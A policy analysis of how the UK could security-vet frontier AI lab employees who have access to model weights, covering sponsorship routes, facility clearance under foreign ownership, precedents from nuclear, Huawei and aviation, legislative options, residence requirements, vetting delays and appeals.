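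This arrangement would save a lab from building its own vetting office. But ADS staff do not see the lab's engineers at work, so they would depend on the lab to report a sudden change in someone's behaviour. A contracting authority would also depend on the lab for this, unless the engineers worked on the authority's premises.

ADS would be a useful sponsor for the eight engineers on the SECRET system, and perhaps for the six readers if the body that supplied the reports confirmed their need in writing. A lab whose only link with the government was voluntary testing could show little need for clearance on the form. It could join ADS, but membership would not create that need.

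### AISI and its parent department

AISI is an attractive candidate to sponsor lab staff because it knows the labs' models better than any other part of government. On 22 July 2026, the government announced that it would break up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and move responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

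The Cabinet Office published *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* in September 2026, which is consistent with AISI's move there from DSIT. On 30 November, AISI's directors published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on a web page whose footer still placed AISI within DSIT, but the footer is probably out of date. The Cabinet Office is therefore the department that would sponsor lab staff on AISI's behalf.

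The Cabinet Office can sponsor contractors on its own classified work. There is no public evidence that it has done so for lab employees involved in AISI's tests, and it normally has no reason to, because the lab's engineers can help with the tests without seeing government secrets.

The position would change if AISI produced classified findings that the lab needed to act on. Suppose AISI's testers found that a model could help with a step in making a biological weapon, and officials classified the details as SECRET. The engineers responsible for the model's safeguards might need to study those details to fix the problem. For one short meeting, the BPSS and written authorisation might be enough. If the engineers needed regular access over several months, the Cabinet Office could argue that it was responsible for classified joint work and sponsor them for SC, even without a contract. That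 would be a reasonable reading of the rules, but officials have not published any procedure for it. The sponsorship would cover the few engineers who read the findings, but not the custodians who guard the weights.

Voluntary testing is also a weak basis for sponsorship, which requires years of aftercare. In a September letter to the AI minister, Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether the labs' voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A lab can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement, and another government may be able to block one. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that in October the White House reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. If the Cabinet Office had sponsored lab staff solely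 because of the tests, the block would have removed its reason for doing so.

Sponsorship by the Cabinet Office would raise a further difficulty. The July reorganisation also placed security vetting in a new OneGov Delivery Agency, which belongs to the Cabinet Office family of organisations. One part of that family would decide that an engineer needed clearance, and another would carry out the checks. This already happens with the department's own civil servants and breaks no rule. But the need for clearance is more open to dispute for employees of a private lab, so an outside body might need to confirm that the Cabinet Office was not sponsoring them too readily.

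### The National Cyber Security Centre

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which is why much of its work is classified. It could sponsor lab employees who worked for it under contract. It would also be the natural sponsor for security staff who regularly read its classified reports on foreign hackers. Without a contract, however, there would be the same uncertainty as for the six readers in the example.

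A secondment would avoid that uncertainty. Under a scheme called Industry 100, companies lend staff to the NCSC, usually part-time, and continue to pay their salaries. A lab's security engineer who worked there one day a week would have a second post, for which a government body was clearly responsible. If that post involved SECRET material, the NCSC could sponsor the engineer for SC on the ordinary ground.

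The engineer could not freely share classified information with uncleared colleagues at the lab, but would know which warnings to take seriously. When the secondment ended, the clearance would lapse unless another organisation had a reason to take it over.

A lab could not properly use secondments to get its custodians vetted. The NCSC would have to find real classified work for each of them, and ten custodians with no relevant skills would add little to its work. The clearance would also be for their one day a week at the NCSC, while the risk to the weights would come from their four days at the lab. A lab might still find the idea tempting because MI5's record checks would not be limited to a custodian's work at the NCSC.

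Voluntarily giving the NCSC access to a model is not a secondment. It would justify clearance only if the lab's staff had to see classified material in return.

### Facility clearance and American ownership

Most lab employees could work on classified projects in government buildings, as they do in the 600-person example. If a lab wanted to hold SECRET material in its own London office, the office would need FSC. A company cannot request FSC itself. A contracting authority must sponsor it, and the contract must require the company to hold the material on its premises. FSC applies to a single site, so approval of a London office would not cover a data centre in Wales or the parent company's headquarters. Every defence supplier with FSC must also go through IPSA.

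FSC has a stricter nationality rule than IPSA. At least half of the company's directors, or half of its "UK Management Board", must be British nationals who live in the UK. Dual nationals count. If the board is evenly split, its chair must be British and have a casting vote. The MOD may insist on a British majority if the contract concerns critical national infrastructure or the site will hold a particularly large amount of classified material.

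Suppose an American lab's British subsidiary has four directors, three of whom live in California. The fourth is British and lives in London. If that director held SC, the subsidiary would meet the board condition for IPSA. For FSC it would have to replace one of the directors in California with a British resident and appoint a British chair. It might instead set up a British management board with the right membership and keep its legal board unchanged, but ISAC would probably want to know which board controlled the classified work.

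The main frontier labs in London are all American-owned, since Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet. American ownership does not rule out FSC, and the MOD has specific rules for suppliers that belong to overseas companies. Its test is whether a foreign interest has the power to direct the company in a way that may be contrary to British national security, even if it has never used that power. ISAC must consider:

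- any evidence of economic or government espionage against the UK;
- any record of unauthorised technology transfer;
- the type and sensitivity of the material the site would hold;
- the nature and extent of the foreign influence;
- the level of foreign ownership or control.

An American parent company should raise less concern about espionage than one from a hostile state, because the US and UK governments already share a great deal of intelligence. Its control over the British subsidiary would be a bigger concern. A parent that owns the whole subsidiary can replace its directors, and may also run its computer accounts, decide who works there and own the model it sells. A British board would offer limited protection if an administrator in San Francisco could read every file on the London network. ISAC would probably want the classified work done on a separate system that only approved people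 in Britain could access.

ISAC must also consider the government of the parent company's home country. The White House's temporary block on model testing showed that American officials could interrupt British work that depended on an American lab. This is more obviously a risk to supply than to secrecy. A department might accept that risk for a drafting tool but hesitate to build a military system on a model that another government could withdraw.

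Under these rules, an American-owned lab could plausibly get FSC for a properly separated London site. The decision would depend heavily on details the company controls, such as who administers its network. If ISAC refuses, it may be unable to tell the company why, because the reasons may be sensitive.

After approval, a company with FSC or IPSA must report any foreign investor's stake of 5 per cent or more. It is unclear whether a lab's wholly owned British subsidiary must report an investor who buys 5 per cent of its American parent. A cautious company would do so, because such an investor might gain influence over the subsidiary. Companies with IPSA must also report appointing anyone who is not British to a job that could influence who holds clearances. This could include a new American head of the London office. Holding FSC makes a company a critical supplier to government under the National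 Security and Investment Act 2021, which allows the government to scrutinise takeovers and investments.

The government's 2018 rules also limit a foreign-owned company with an approved site to bringing over a manageable number of foreign nationals from its parent, and they need the department's approval to see classified information. The foreign-ownership section of the MOD's 2024 guidance has no such limit. A civilian department might still apply the 2018 limit, which would be awkward for a lab that routinely moves researchers between California and London.

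### The labs' contracts and memoranda

Publicly known agreements between the labs and the government are either contracts to buy a product or service, or memoranda of understanding that record how the parties intend to cooperate.

Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum with DSIT in 2025, covering matters such as the use of AI in public services and work with the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. None of these memoranda would satisfy the IPSA condition on contracts. If officials working under a memorandum needed to share SECRET material with lab staff, that access could justify clearance, but the memorandum alone would not.

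In October 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement to provide ChatGPT to staff at the Ministry of Justice. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that the government had chosen it to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the main government website. Both appear to be civilian work at OFFICIAL, so they would give few if any lab employees a reason to hold SC and would not count as defence contracts for IPSA.

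Google is in a stronger position, because in September 2025 its cloud business announced a contract with the MOD for secure cloud services. Applicants for IPSA status need a contract or subcontract of their own, so Google DeepMind could not qualify through that contract if a different Google company signed it. But if that company had IPSA status, it could sponsor Google DeepMind engineers who worked on the project.

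Anthropic's recruitment in London for work with the MOD and intelligence agencies suggests it has defence contracts or expects to win some. Classified contracts may never become public, so the known agreements probably don't show every lab that already has a sponsor.

Outsiders cannot check a lab's FSC status either. The MOD treats the fact that a site has FSC as OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, because publicity could attract spies. A company may tell only government personnel and other companies with FSC, and must not mention it in advertising or publicity. No frontier lab has announced that it holds FSC, but a lab that held it would not be allowed to announce it. The labs' adverts for engineers with SC or DV do not prove that the labs hold FSC, because those engineers might do all their classified work on the customer's premises.

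## How private staff in nuclear, telecoms and aviation are cleared, and whether AI could follow

Some private employees have clearances even though their company does no classified work for the government. Britain vets people at nuclear sites and airports because of the damage they could do there. For years it also vetted engineers at a laboratory in Oxfordshire run by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. In each case the state decided that certain posts were sensitive before anyone applied, and nobody has yet done this for the staff responsible for a private AI lab's model weights.

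### Nuclear sites

The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003 require the operator of a civil nuclear site to have and follow a security plan approved by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a statutory regulator. The operator must make sure that everyone in a post the plan lists for vetting has ONR's approval, and commits an offence if it breaks the regulations. The operator therefore never has to persuade a customer department that its staff need clearance.

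The operator and ONR start with what a person in the post could reach when they decide its clearance level. International rules sort nuclear material into categories by type and quantity. Two kilograms of unirradiated plutonium is enough for Category I, the category that requires DV. In other posts, the risk is that the person could sabotage equipment and release radiation, or read sensitive information about how the site is protected. A worker in a plutonium store may therefore need a higher clearance than a control-room engineer at a power station, even if the engineer is more senior.

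Foreign ownership has not prevented private staff from being cleared. The French state owns EDF, which runs all of Britain's working nuclear power stations, and EDF's British staff go through vetting like everyone else in the industry.

A similar scheme for AI would be harder to design because there is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and two kilograms will be as dangerous in ten years as they are now. The government could use a test such as AISI's hardest cyber range as a threshold for models, but freely available models might pass the same test a year later, and officials would then have to keep revising the list of posts.

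A nuclear operator also cannot move its reactor to avoid a British vetting rule, but an AI lab could avoid one within an afternoon by withdrawing its London staff's access to the model weights. The regulator would then have nobody to vet. This would reduce the risk from insiders in London but make the weights no safer anywhere else.

### The Huawei centre

Huawei supplied equipment for important parts of Britain's telephone and broadband networks, and officials feared that the Chinese government might use it for spying or sabotage. In 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an agreement with the British government. The centre's engineers looked for weaknesses in Huawei's products, including their source code. They worked for Huawei, which also paid for the centre.

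From 2014 an oversight board of officials, Huawei executives and representatives of the network operators published annual reports on the centre. According to these reports, all the centre's staff had to hold DV, and the NCSC, which GCHQ set up in 2016, sponsored them on behalf of the government. Before then, GCHQ sponsored them itself. New recruits worked under escort until their clearance came through, which typically took six months.

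A British intelligence agency was thus sponsoring employees of a Chinese company for the highest standard clearance, without a defence contract or a law that required it. American ownership could hardly be a reason in principle to refuse OpenAI or Anthropic the same arrangement.

In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and recommended that the engineers work for GCHQ instead. A review by the National Security Adviser later that year kept them at Huawei, mainly to preserve their access to the company's code and designers, but gave GCHQ a leading role in senior appointments. Outside auditors then audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year.

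The engineers do seem to have been willing to criticise their employer. In 2019 the oversight board used their findings to report serious defects in how Huawei developed software, and said it could give only limited assurance that the risks were manageable. Vetting had made the engineers more trustworthy, but it could not fix those defects. In 2020 the government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027.

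This precedent fits some lab employees better than others. The Banbury engineers were checking their company on the state's behalf and learned about weaknesses in networks that the whole country depended on, so GCHQ had its own reasons to want them vetted. A custodian of model weights, by contrast, protects the company's property on its behalf. The closest equivalent at a lab would be a team that inspected its models or its security for the British government.

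### Airports and airlines

The Accreditation Check covers jobs that are far more ordinary, such as repairing engines or selling sandwiches near the gates. Anyone who goes unescorted into an airport's security restricted area needs a pass, and aviation security law requires background checks before the airport can issue one. The Department for Transport sets the policy, and the Civil Aviation Authority checks that the industry follows it.

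The employer or airport confirms the applicant's identity and accounts for at least the past five years of work, study and gaps. UKSV then carries out the Accreditation Check, which draws on criminal and MI5 records. Airports normally handle applications for their own passes, and airlines handle those for their crew. The employer usually pays.

The aviation rule depends on where a person can go, so nobody has to estimate how much harm a particular airport sandwich seller could do. A rule for AI labs could likewise cover everyone with unsupervised access to machines that hold readable model weights. Auditors could check compliance against the lab's access records.

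The Accreditation Check itself would be a poor choice for those people because, like CTC, it does not look into an applicant's finances.

### What the labs lack

The table compares the three sectors with a frontier lab that does no classified work.

| Sector | Legal duty | Responsible body | Sensitive posts | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil nuclear | Yes: regulations require an approved plan and approved staff | ONR | Listed in each site's security plan | Mainly the operators |
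| Huawei centre | No: an agreement with the government | GCHQ, later the NCSC | Every post at the centre | Huawei funded the centre |
| Aviation | Yes: security law requires checks before unescorted access | Department for Transport and Civil Aviation Authority | Any post with unescorted access to restricted areas | Usually the employer |
| Frontier lab without classified work | No | None | No official list | Nobody yet |

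Money is the easiest gap to fill. A company that spends billions of pounds on computing could pay for a few hundred clearances, and would probably prefer to if that made the process faster. Drawing up a list of posts would take more work, but the labs already know who can access their model weights, and officials could adapt the job grades in the draft security standard by Thiergart and colleagues.

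The main obstacle for AI labs is that no government department has accepted responsibility for the risk. A public body had done so in every sector in the table, and without one a lab has nobody to send its list to. The lack of a legal duty is a smaller problem, because the Huawei case suggests that one is not essential if a company is willing to cooperate.

### What ministers and MPs proposed in 2026

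In September 2024 the government added data centres to the country's critical national infrastructure, the sectors whose loss would do serious harm to essential services or national security. This gave them more government support in a crisis. The status is a policy designation with no legal force of its own, so it did not oblige any operator to vet its staff. It might help an operator argue for CTC at a particular site if officials thought the site was a likely terrorist target.

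The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is close to becoming law. It would extend direct regulation to data centres and designated "critical suppliers", although many of its reforms will need secondary legislation, as Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains. The Bill has moved slowly, and Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) noted in May that it would carry over into a new session of Parliament. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the Bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

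Its main duties concern incident reporting. A regulated company would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. Data centre operators would also have to notify any customers an incident had probably harmed. A lab that rented space in a data centre might therefore hear about a break-in sooner, but it would know no more about the technicians who worked there.

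On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it goes much further and could let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. If an energy company or data centre used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier.

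Even on Smith's reading, these powers apply to companies and models. A government that can inspect a developer might ask how the company screens its staff, but inspecting the company doesn't start a vetting application for any of them.

In September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill as govt weighs* that ministers were also exploring a more direct power to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. Depending on its wording, such a power could cover a lab's employees as well as its customers. It would then resemble the aviation rule, but would control access to a model instead of a restricted area.

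None of this is a plan to vet lab staff. In a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the AI minister, Narayan, said that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to manage the risks of advanced AI, but the statement does not mention vetting their employees. It sets out the same measures as the Cabinet Office's October announcement, which also covered ways to check developers' claims. The minister promised to consider how companies might report near misses, which could include a failed attempt to copy model weights if the final rules were broad enough.

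MPs have asked for much more regulation than ministers have offered. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the lack of legal powers to access models, require incident reports and halt a deployment. Staff vetting is not among them. The closest is the fourth gap, weak controls over how labs train, contain and use models before release, because a legal duty to contain a model could sensibly cover the people able to let it out.

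On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave a parliamentary committee four principles for AI, in an exchange published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). One was that independent experts, possibly "embedded within the AI labs", should check how developers manage risks. Another was that developers should keep powerful models in the hands of "good actors". Burnham did not propose vetting the labs' own staff to achieve either.

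Embedded experts would be the simplest people in a lab to clear. If they reported to the government and used classified material about threats, a department could sponsor them much as the NCSC sponsored the engineers in Banbury. They would probably face the same doubts about their independence. Byrne complained in the same exchange that Anthropic had redacted much of what one evaluator had written about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe.

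But clearing inspectors would not reduce the risk posed by the people who hold the weights. To vet those people, the government would still have to create a sponsor for them, which it could do through policy, a new function for an existing body, or an Act of Parliament.

### A department adopts the posts

The quickest route would be for a minister to announce that a named department was responsible for certain posts at frontier labs. This could be the Cabinet Office, which now has AISI, or the NCSC could take it on through GCHQ. The Cabinet Office would add access to the most capable models' weights to its guidance on clearance levels, which would settle whether the equal-damage clause covers private property. The department would then sign an agreement with each lab listing the posts and setting out who pays and who handles aftercare. The agreement would also have to cover what happens when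 someone fails vetting.

If the lab consented, none of this would need a new law. The first agreement could cover only the ten custodians in the earlier example, and the department could add infrastructure engineers later.

The main objection is that a lab could withdraw. Huawei accepted the Banbury centre because it wanted to keep selling equipment in Britain. The frontier labs have more bargaining power because the government wants early access to their models for testing. If UKSV refused clearance to a lab's most valuable engineer, the lab might end the agreement rather than move the engineer to other work, and the department could do little about it.

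In return, the government can offer a check against MI5's records, which a lab cannot search itself. A lab might accept a few unwelcome refusals to get that check. Departments could also make an agreement a condition of buying a lab's most capable models, though this would have little effect on a company that earned almost all its revenue elsewhere.

Under the scheme, the state would look into the private lives of employees and their families partly to protect a company's trade secrets. Ministers could defend this for a model whose theft would endanger the public, but less easily for an older model that the company might still want to protect for commercial reasons. The agreement should therefore remove posts from the list once theft of the weights would no longer endanger the public, even if the company would like to keep them on it.

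### AISI or another body becomes the sponsor

A department could accept responsibility for the posts and leave the daily work to a specialist body. AISI is an obvious choice because its staff understand what someone with particular permissions could do to a model.

AISI would need a formal remit, registered sponsors, secure personnel records and an aftercare team to do this. The Cabinet Office would still have to change the clearance criteria.

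The workload could be large for an organisation of AISI's size. In the earlier example, protecting one lab's weights as SECRET added 70 clearances, so three such labs would add 210. AISI has little more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan. Each cleared person would also need aftercare for as long as they held the post.

In a speech on 12 October, the AI minister said that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories before 1833, but that they achieved little until the state had inspectors to enforce them. Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) uses this history to argue for expert institutions. It applies equally to vetting, because a sponsor with too few staff would grant clearances and then lose track of the people who held them.

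The more serious objection is that sponsorship could damage AISI's relationship with the labs. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that AISI "is not a regulator" and has relied on voluntary cooperation. AISI's researchers depend on engineers talking openly about what went wrong in a test. Engineers might be more guarded if AISI could report doubts about them to UKSV and put their jobs at risk.

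Separate teams would reduce this problem, but using a different body might avoid it. The National Protective Security Authority, the part of MI5 that advises organisations on physical and personnel security, already works on insider threats. It could identify the sensitive posts with technical advice from AISI, and the NCSC or the Cabinet Office could act as sponsor. The labs would have to deal with more organisations, but their engineers could talk to AISI without wondering whether what they said would end up in their vetting files.

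### Parliament names labs or data centres as critical

An Act could give AI something like the nuclear system. It would define "frontier lab", appoint a regulator, and forbid labs from giving anyone without a clearance unsupervised access to protected weights. It would also have to require the government to process the applications. Otherwise a backlog at UKSV could put a lab in breach of the law or force it to stop work.

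The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill amends the existing network security regulations to cover data centres. Those regulations require companies to take "appropriate and proportionate technical and organisational measures" against risks. A regulator could read that as including careful background checks, but it would be a stretch to include national security vetting, which a company has no power to carry out. To require vetting, new secondary legislation would at least have to name the posts and the sponsor, and a duty this intrusive arguably belongs in an Act that Parliament can debate in full.

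Data centres are also the wrong target if the aim is to protect weights from insiders, because a rule for their operators would miss lab engineers who work elsewhere and any copy of the weights in an American data centre. A rule for labs would cover the engineers, and could make the lab responsible for its suppliers' technicians.

The law would need a workable definition of a frontier lab. Carla Baker, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said the success of mandatory incident reporting would depend partly on what counts as "frontier" (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The same is true of vetting. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would be easy to check, but would miss a small model that was unusually good at breaking into networks. A threshold based on test results would catch that model, but the lab might not know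 its staff needed clearance until months after they had started work on it.

The main objection is that Britain might lose more than it gained. Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, where a British law would have little power over them. They could respond by moving sensitive work out of London or by releasing models later in Britain. Smith argues that regulation is already delaying British releases, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU.

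Those numbers are weak evidence against vetting. Britain had no general AI law when companies made these decisions, so other rules or commercial priorities must explain at least some of the delays. A vetting duty would also apply to employees who could access the weights, not to product releases. The risk that labs would move jobs is more believable. A lab could also keep its London researchers but give them no direct access to weights.

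Legislation also looks unlikely, since ministers have ruled out a new AI law for now. Until that changes, a voluntary agreement with a willing department is the only one of these routes a lab could realistically propose.

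## Which employees could be cleared: residence, nationality, delay and refusal

A sponsor can open an application but cannot guarantee that it will succeed. Frontier labs recruit from all over the world, and UKSV finds it harder to check people who have recently moved to Britain because there are fewer British records about them. The difficulty comes from where people have lived rather than their nationality, so a British citizen just back from ten years in California may be harder to clear than a French citizen who has spent those ten years in Edinburgh.

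### How long someone must have lived in the UK

The official guidance on clearance levels, *National security vetting*, sets no minimum period of residence for CTC, SC or DV. The nearest thing to a general rule is in the 2018 edition of the vetting policy, where the Cabinet Office asks for enough time in the UK to allow "meaningful checks", which "may range from 3 to 10 years" depending on the level. A shorter stay does not necessarily rule someone out, but whoever decides the case must consider which checks are possible and whether they would give enough assurance.

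Employers and sponsors have turned this into firmer numbers, but the numbers differ. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives one set on its careers page, another in its July advert for a security engineer, and a third in an advert for a different technical post. The trade association ADS gives conflicting numbers within a single document.

| Source | CTC | SC | DV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office policy, 2018 | 3 to 10 years, depending on level | 3 to 10 years, depending on level | 3 to 10 years, depending on level |
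| AISI careers page | Usually 2 or more | Usually 2 or more | Usually 10 or more |
| AISI security engineer advert | – | Normally 5 | – |
| AISI advert for another technical post | – | Typically 2 | Around 5 |
| ADS, descriptions of each level | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| ADS, answers to common questions | – | 5 | 3 |

The three-year figure for DV is almost certainly a mistake. In the same set of answers, ADS says it issues SC for five years and DV for three, so someone probably copied the wrong numbers. AISI's two-year figure for SC is harder to explain. It may be the shortest period of residence with which applicants have succeeded, while applicants can normally rely on five years.

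The best working figures for UK residence are three years for CTC, five for SC and ten for DV. The lowest and highest match the ends of the Cabinet Office's range, but all three are guidance, and a department can accept less. A lab sponsored by ADS may find less flexibility, since ADS tells applicants that they "must" have lived in the UK for these periods.

A stricter rule applies to classified material from abroad. Under the UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021), someone who is not British must work for a UK contractor and have lived in the UK continuously for the past five years before the government will consider vetting them. This could affect a non-British lab engineer on a British project that used reports from NATO or an allied government. CTC does not give anyone access to such material, however long they have lived in the UK.

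A department's decision to make an exception probably depends on what can replace the missing British records. The Alan Turing Institute asks applicants for a DV post to explain where they lived and why if they have spent less than ten years in the UK. A soldier's posting to Cyprus would be easier to verify than four years of freelance work in several countries. SC checks can include criminal and security records from relevant foreign countries, which are more useful if the country is friendly and keeps good records.

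### What is closed to foreign nationals

Foreign nationals can in principle hold any of the three clearances. ADS tells its members there is no nationality requirement, although a foreign or dual national's clearance may carry restrictions. AISI hires people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsors their visas. It invited applicants of any nationality for the security engineer post, which required SC.

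AISI's non-technical staff must meet the civil service nationality rules, for instance by being Commonwealth citizens or having indefinite leave to remain. Those rules govern who may work for the Crown, so they don't apply to a private lab's employees. Nor does the restriction that reserves some civil service posts for UK nationals, most of which involve security, intelligence or diplomacy. MI5, MI6 and GCHQ recruit only British citizens.

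The restriction that a lab is more likely to meet is on documents. Officials can mark material "UK EYES ONLY", and nobody may then show it to a foreign national without the consent of whoever produced it. An Australian engineer with DV could work on a TOP SECRET system and still be unable to read some of the files on it. A department might decide that this made the post impractical for anyone who was not British, and say so in the contract. (The British directors and security controllers required for IPSA and FSC are a separate matter.)

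Nationality can also affect the assessment itself, for instance if an applicant's parents still live in a country whose government might use them to put pressure on the applicant. But nationality is a poor guide to this risk, since a British citizen with close family in Iran might cause more concern than a Canadian with no ties outside Canada and Britain. According to UKSV's guidance for applicants, personal circumstances matter only if they make someone vulnerable to pressure or likely to commit security breaches, and assessors must not let cultural bias affect their judgement.

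### How many lab employees this could affect

No frontier lab appears to publish the nationalities of its London staff, and there seems to be no reliable count for AI researchers in Britain as a whole. As a rough guide, people born abroad made up about 41 per cent of London's population in the 2021 census, and foreign nationals hold about a third of academic posts at British universities. Foreign nationals probably make up more than a third of a frontier lab's London staff, because the labs compete internationally for a small number of specialists.

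Neither figure shows how long people have lived in Britain, which matters more for vetting. Many foreign researchers came as students and have been in the country for ten years. Many others have since become British.

The 600-person lab in the earlier example would need 84 people with SC if the government protected its weights as SECRET. If a quarter of them had arrived in the UK within the past five years, 21 would fall short of the usual residence period. Restricting administrator rights would cut the total to 36, and nine would fall short if the proportion were the same. The problem would be much worse for weights protected as TOP SECRET, because few people in a young workforce have both the right skills and ten years' continuous residence.

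### An engineer who moved to London three years ago

Suppose one of the lab's infrastructure engineers is a Canadian who moved from Toronto exactly three years ago. She has a clean record and no debts, and a department is willing to sponsor her.

She has just reached the usual residence period for CTC. For SC, she meets the figure on AISI's careers page but is two years short of the one in its security advert. ADS would probably tell her to wait. A department could go ahead if it thought Canadian police records, credit records and references covered the two missing years well enough. Canada is a close intelligence ally, so her chances would be better than those of someone who arrived from Russia on the same day.

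DV would be unrealistic for another seven years unless the department made a large exception. She could not be vetted for international classified material for another two years, even if her own government had shared it with Britain.

A British colleague who moved from Toronto on the same day would have the same gap in his records and could have the same trouble getting SC. But he could read UK EYES ONLY documents once cleared, and the five-year rule on international material would not apply to him.

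While she waits for clearance, the Canadian engineer could work on OFFICIAL projects after passing the BPSS, and might attend an occasional supervised SECRET briefing. A new clearance requirement for access to model weights would be harder to handle, because she may already have that access. The government could let existing staff keep their access while they wait, but that would leave the risk in place for up to two years. Making the lab remove it on the first day could leave too few people to run its clusters. A sensible policy would probably phase the requirement in, starting with the custodians.

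### How long vetting takes

In 2023 UKSV aimed to complete 85 per cent of CTC and SC cases within 25 days and 85 per cent of DV cases within 95 days, according to UKAuthority. It had been missing both targets since 2021. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) found that UKSV met the DV target in only 7 per cent of cases in April 2022, and the CTC and SC target in only 15 per cent that September. By November 2022 these figures had recovered to 54 per cent for DV and 36 per cent for CTC and SC. DV renewals were then taking an average of 255 days, against a target of 200.

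Old technology contributed to the delays. The Stack (2023) reported that UKSV had written off the intended replacement for a slow computer system and was still using the old one, which it had wanted to abandon in 2018. The share of DV cases taking more than 180 days had risen from under 4 per cent in 2019–20 to 30 per cent in 2022–23.

The minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in November 2025 that a recovery programme had finished in April 2024 and that UKSV was meeting all its targets (Parallel Parliament). He said the same in April 2026 when an MP asked about the longest recent waits (Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026)). But he declined to publish detailed performance data, arguing that publication could prejudice national security, and gave no averages when another MP asked for them at each clearance level.

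This is hard to reconcile with the advice from ADS, which tells its members to allow at least six to eight weeks for SC and six to ten months for DV. Even if UKSV counts only working days, its old targets come to five weeks for SC and 19 weeks for DV. In October 2025 the MP for Barrow, where BAE Systems builds nuclear submarines, told the Commons that constituents had lost job offers because of delays (Westminster Brief, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, 2025).

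Both accounts could be true. A target of 85 per cent allows UKSV to miss the deadline in about one case in seven, and ADS has good reason to give its members cautious estimates. Frontier lab staff may be more likely than most applicants to face delays, because many have lived and worked in several countries. A lab would be wise to plan around ADS's figures.

The labs would add little to UKSV's workload. UKSV received an average of 164,700 CTC and SC applications and 17,900 DV applications a year in the period the National Audit Office examined. Three labs like the one in the example would need 210 more clearances to protect their weights, which is about 0.1 per cent of a year's CTC and SC cases. If all 210 were DV, they would make up 1.2 per cent of a year's DV cases and would arrive at about the same time.

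### Who pays

Departments and agencies pay UKSV for the vetting they request, and applicants do not pay for their own clearances. UKSV does not appear to publish its current prices. A lab's contract would have to settle whether the lab or the department ultimately paid.

For a lab, the wait would probably cost more than the checks. AISI advertised its security engineer post at salaries from £65,000 to £145,000. If an engineer on the midpoint of £105,000 could do no useful work while waiting, the lab would spend about £16,000 on salary during an eight-week wait for SC and £87,500 during a ten-month wait for DV. Labs often pay more than the government. They could give most people other work, so the real cost would be lower, but a small company that had hired someone for a single classified contract might have nothing else for them to do.

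New recruits also carry some of this risk. UKSV warns applicants not to leave their current job until the sponsor has confirmed both the clearance and a start date.

### Why departments refuse clearance

Under the Cabinet Office's policy, a department may refuse or withdraw a clearance because of:

- links with people, groups or activities that threaten national security;
- circumstances or conduct that could expose the person to pressure;
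- dishonesty or a lack of integrity;
- other signs of unreliability.

Neither a criminal conviction nor an entry in MI5's records automatically leads to refusal. But the department may refuse someone for hiding or lying about a matter it would otherwise have ignored.

UKSV's guidance says that people who are refused clearance will be told and, where possible, given some indication of why. National security or the confidentiality of a source may prevent this. Someone applying for a job with a new employer has no legal right to the reasons if the decision was on security grounds.

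Too little time in the UK is a different kind of problem, because it does not suggest that the applicant has done anything wrong. A lab should make sure its managers understand this. Otherwise, if the Canadian engineer's application fails, her colleagues could wonder what the government found out about her.

### Internal appeals and the Security Vetting Appeals Panel

Every department that makes vetting decisions must have an internal appeal process, open to its own employees and to anyone working for it under contract, including the employees of a contracted company. The person who hears the appeal must have had no part in the original decision. They see all the material behind it, and may ask MI5 or the police for the information their advice was based on.

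Someone who loses has 28 days from receiving the result to appeal to the Security Vetting Appeals Panel, an independent body set up in 1997. Retired senior judges chair the panel and sit with lay members. The appellant may bring a friend to the hearing to help present the case. In exceptional cases where the decision depends on secret evidence, the panel may offer a special advocate.

The Security Vetting Appeals Panel can only make recommendations, but departments "invariably" follow them, according to its *Security Vetting Appeal Panel Terms of Reference* (2024). It cannot award compensation. It hears cases about CTC, SC and DV but not the BPSS, so an employee whose company failed them on the BPSS would have to raise it with the company.

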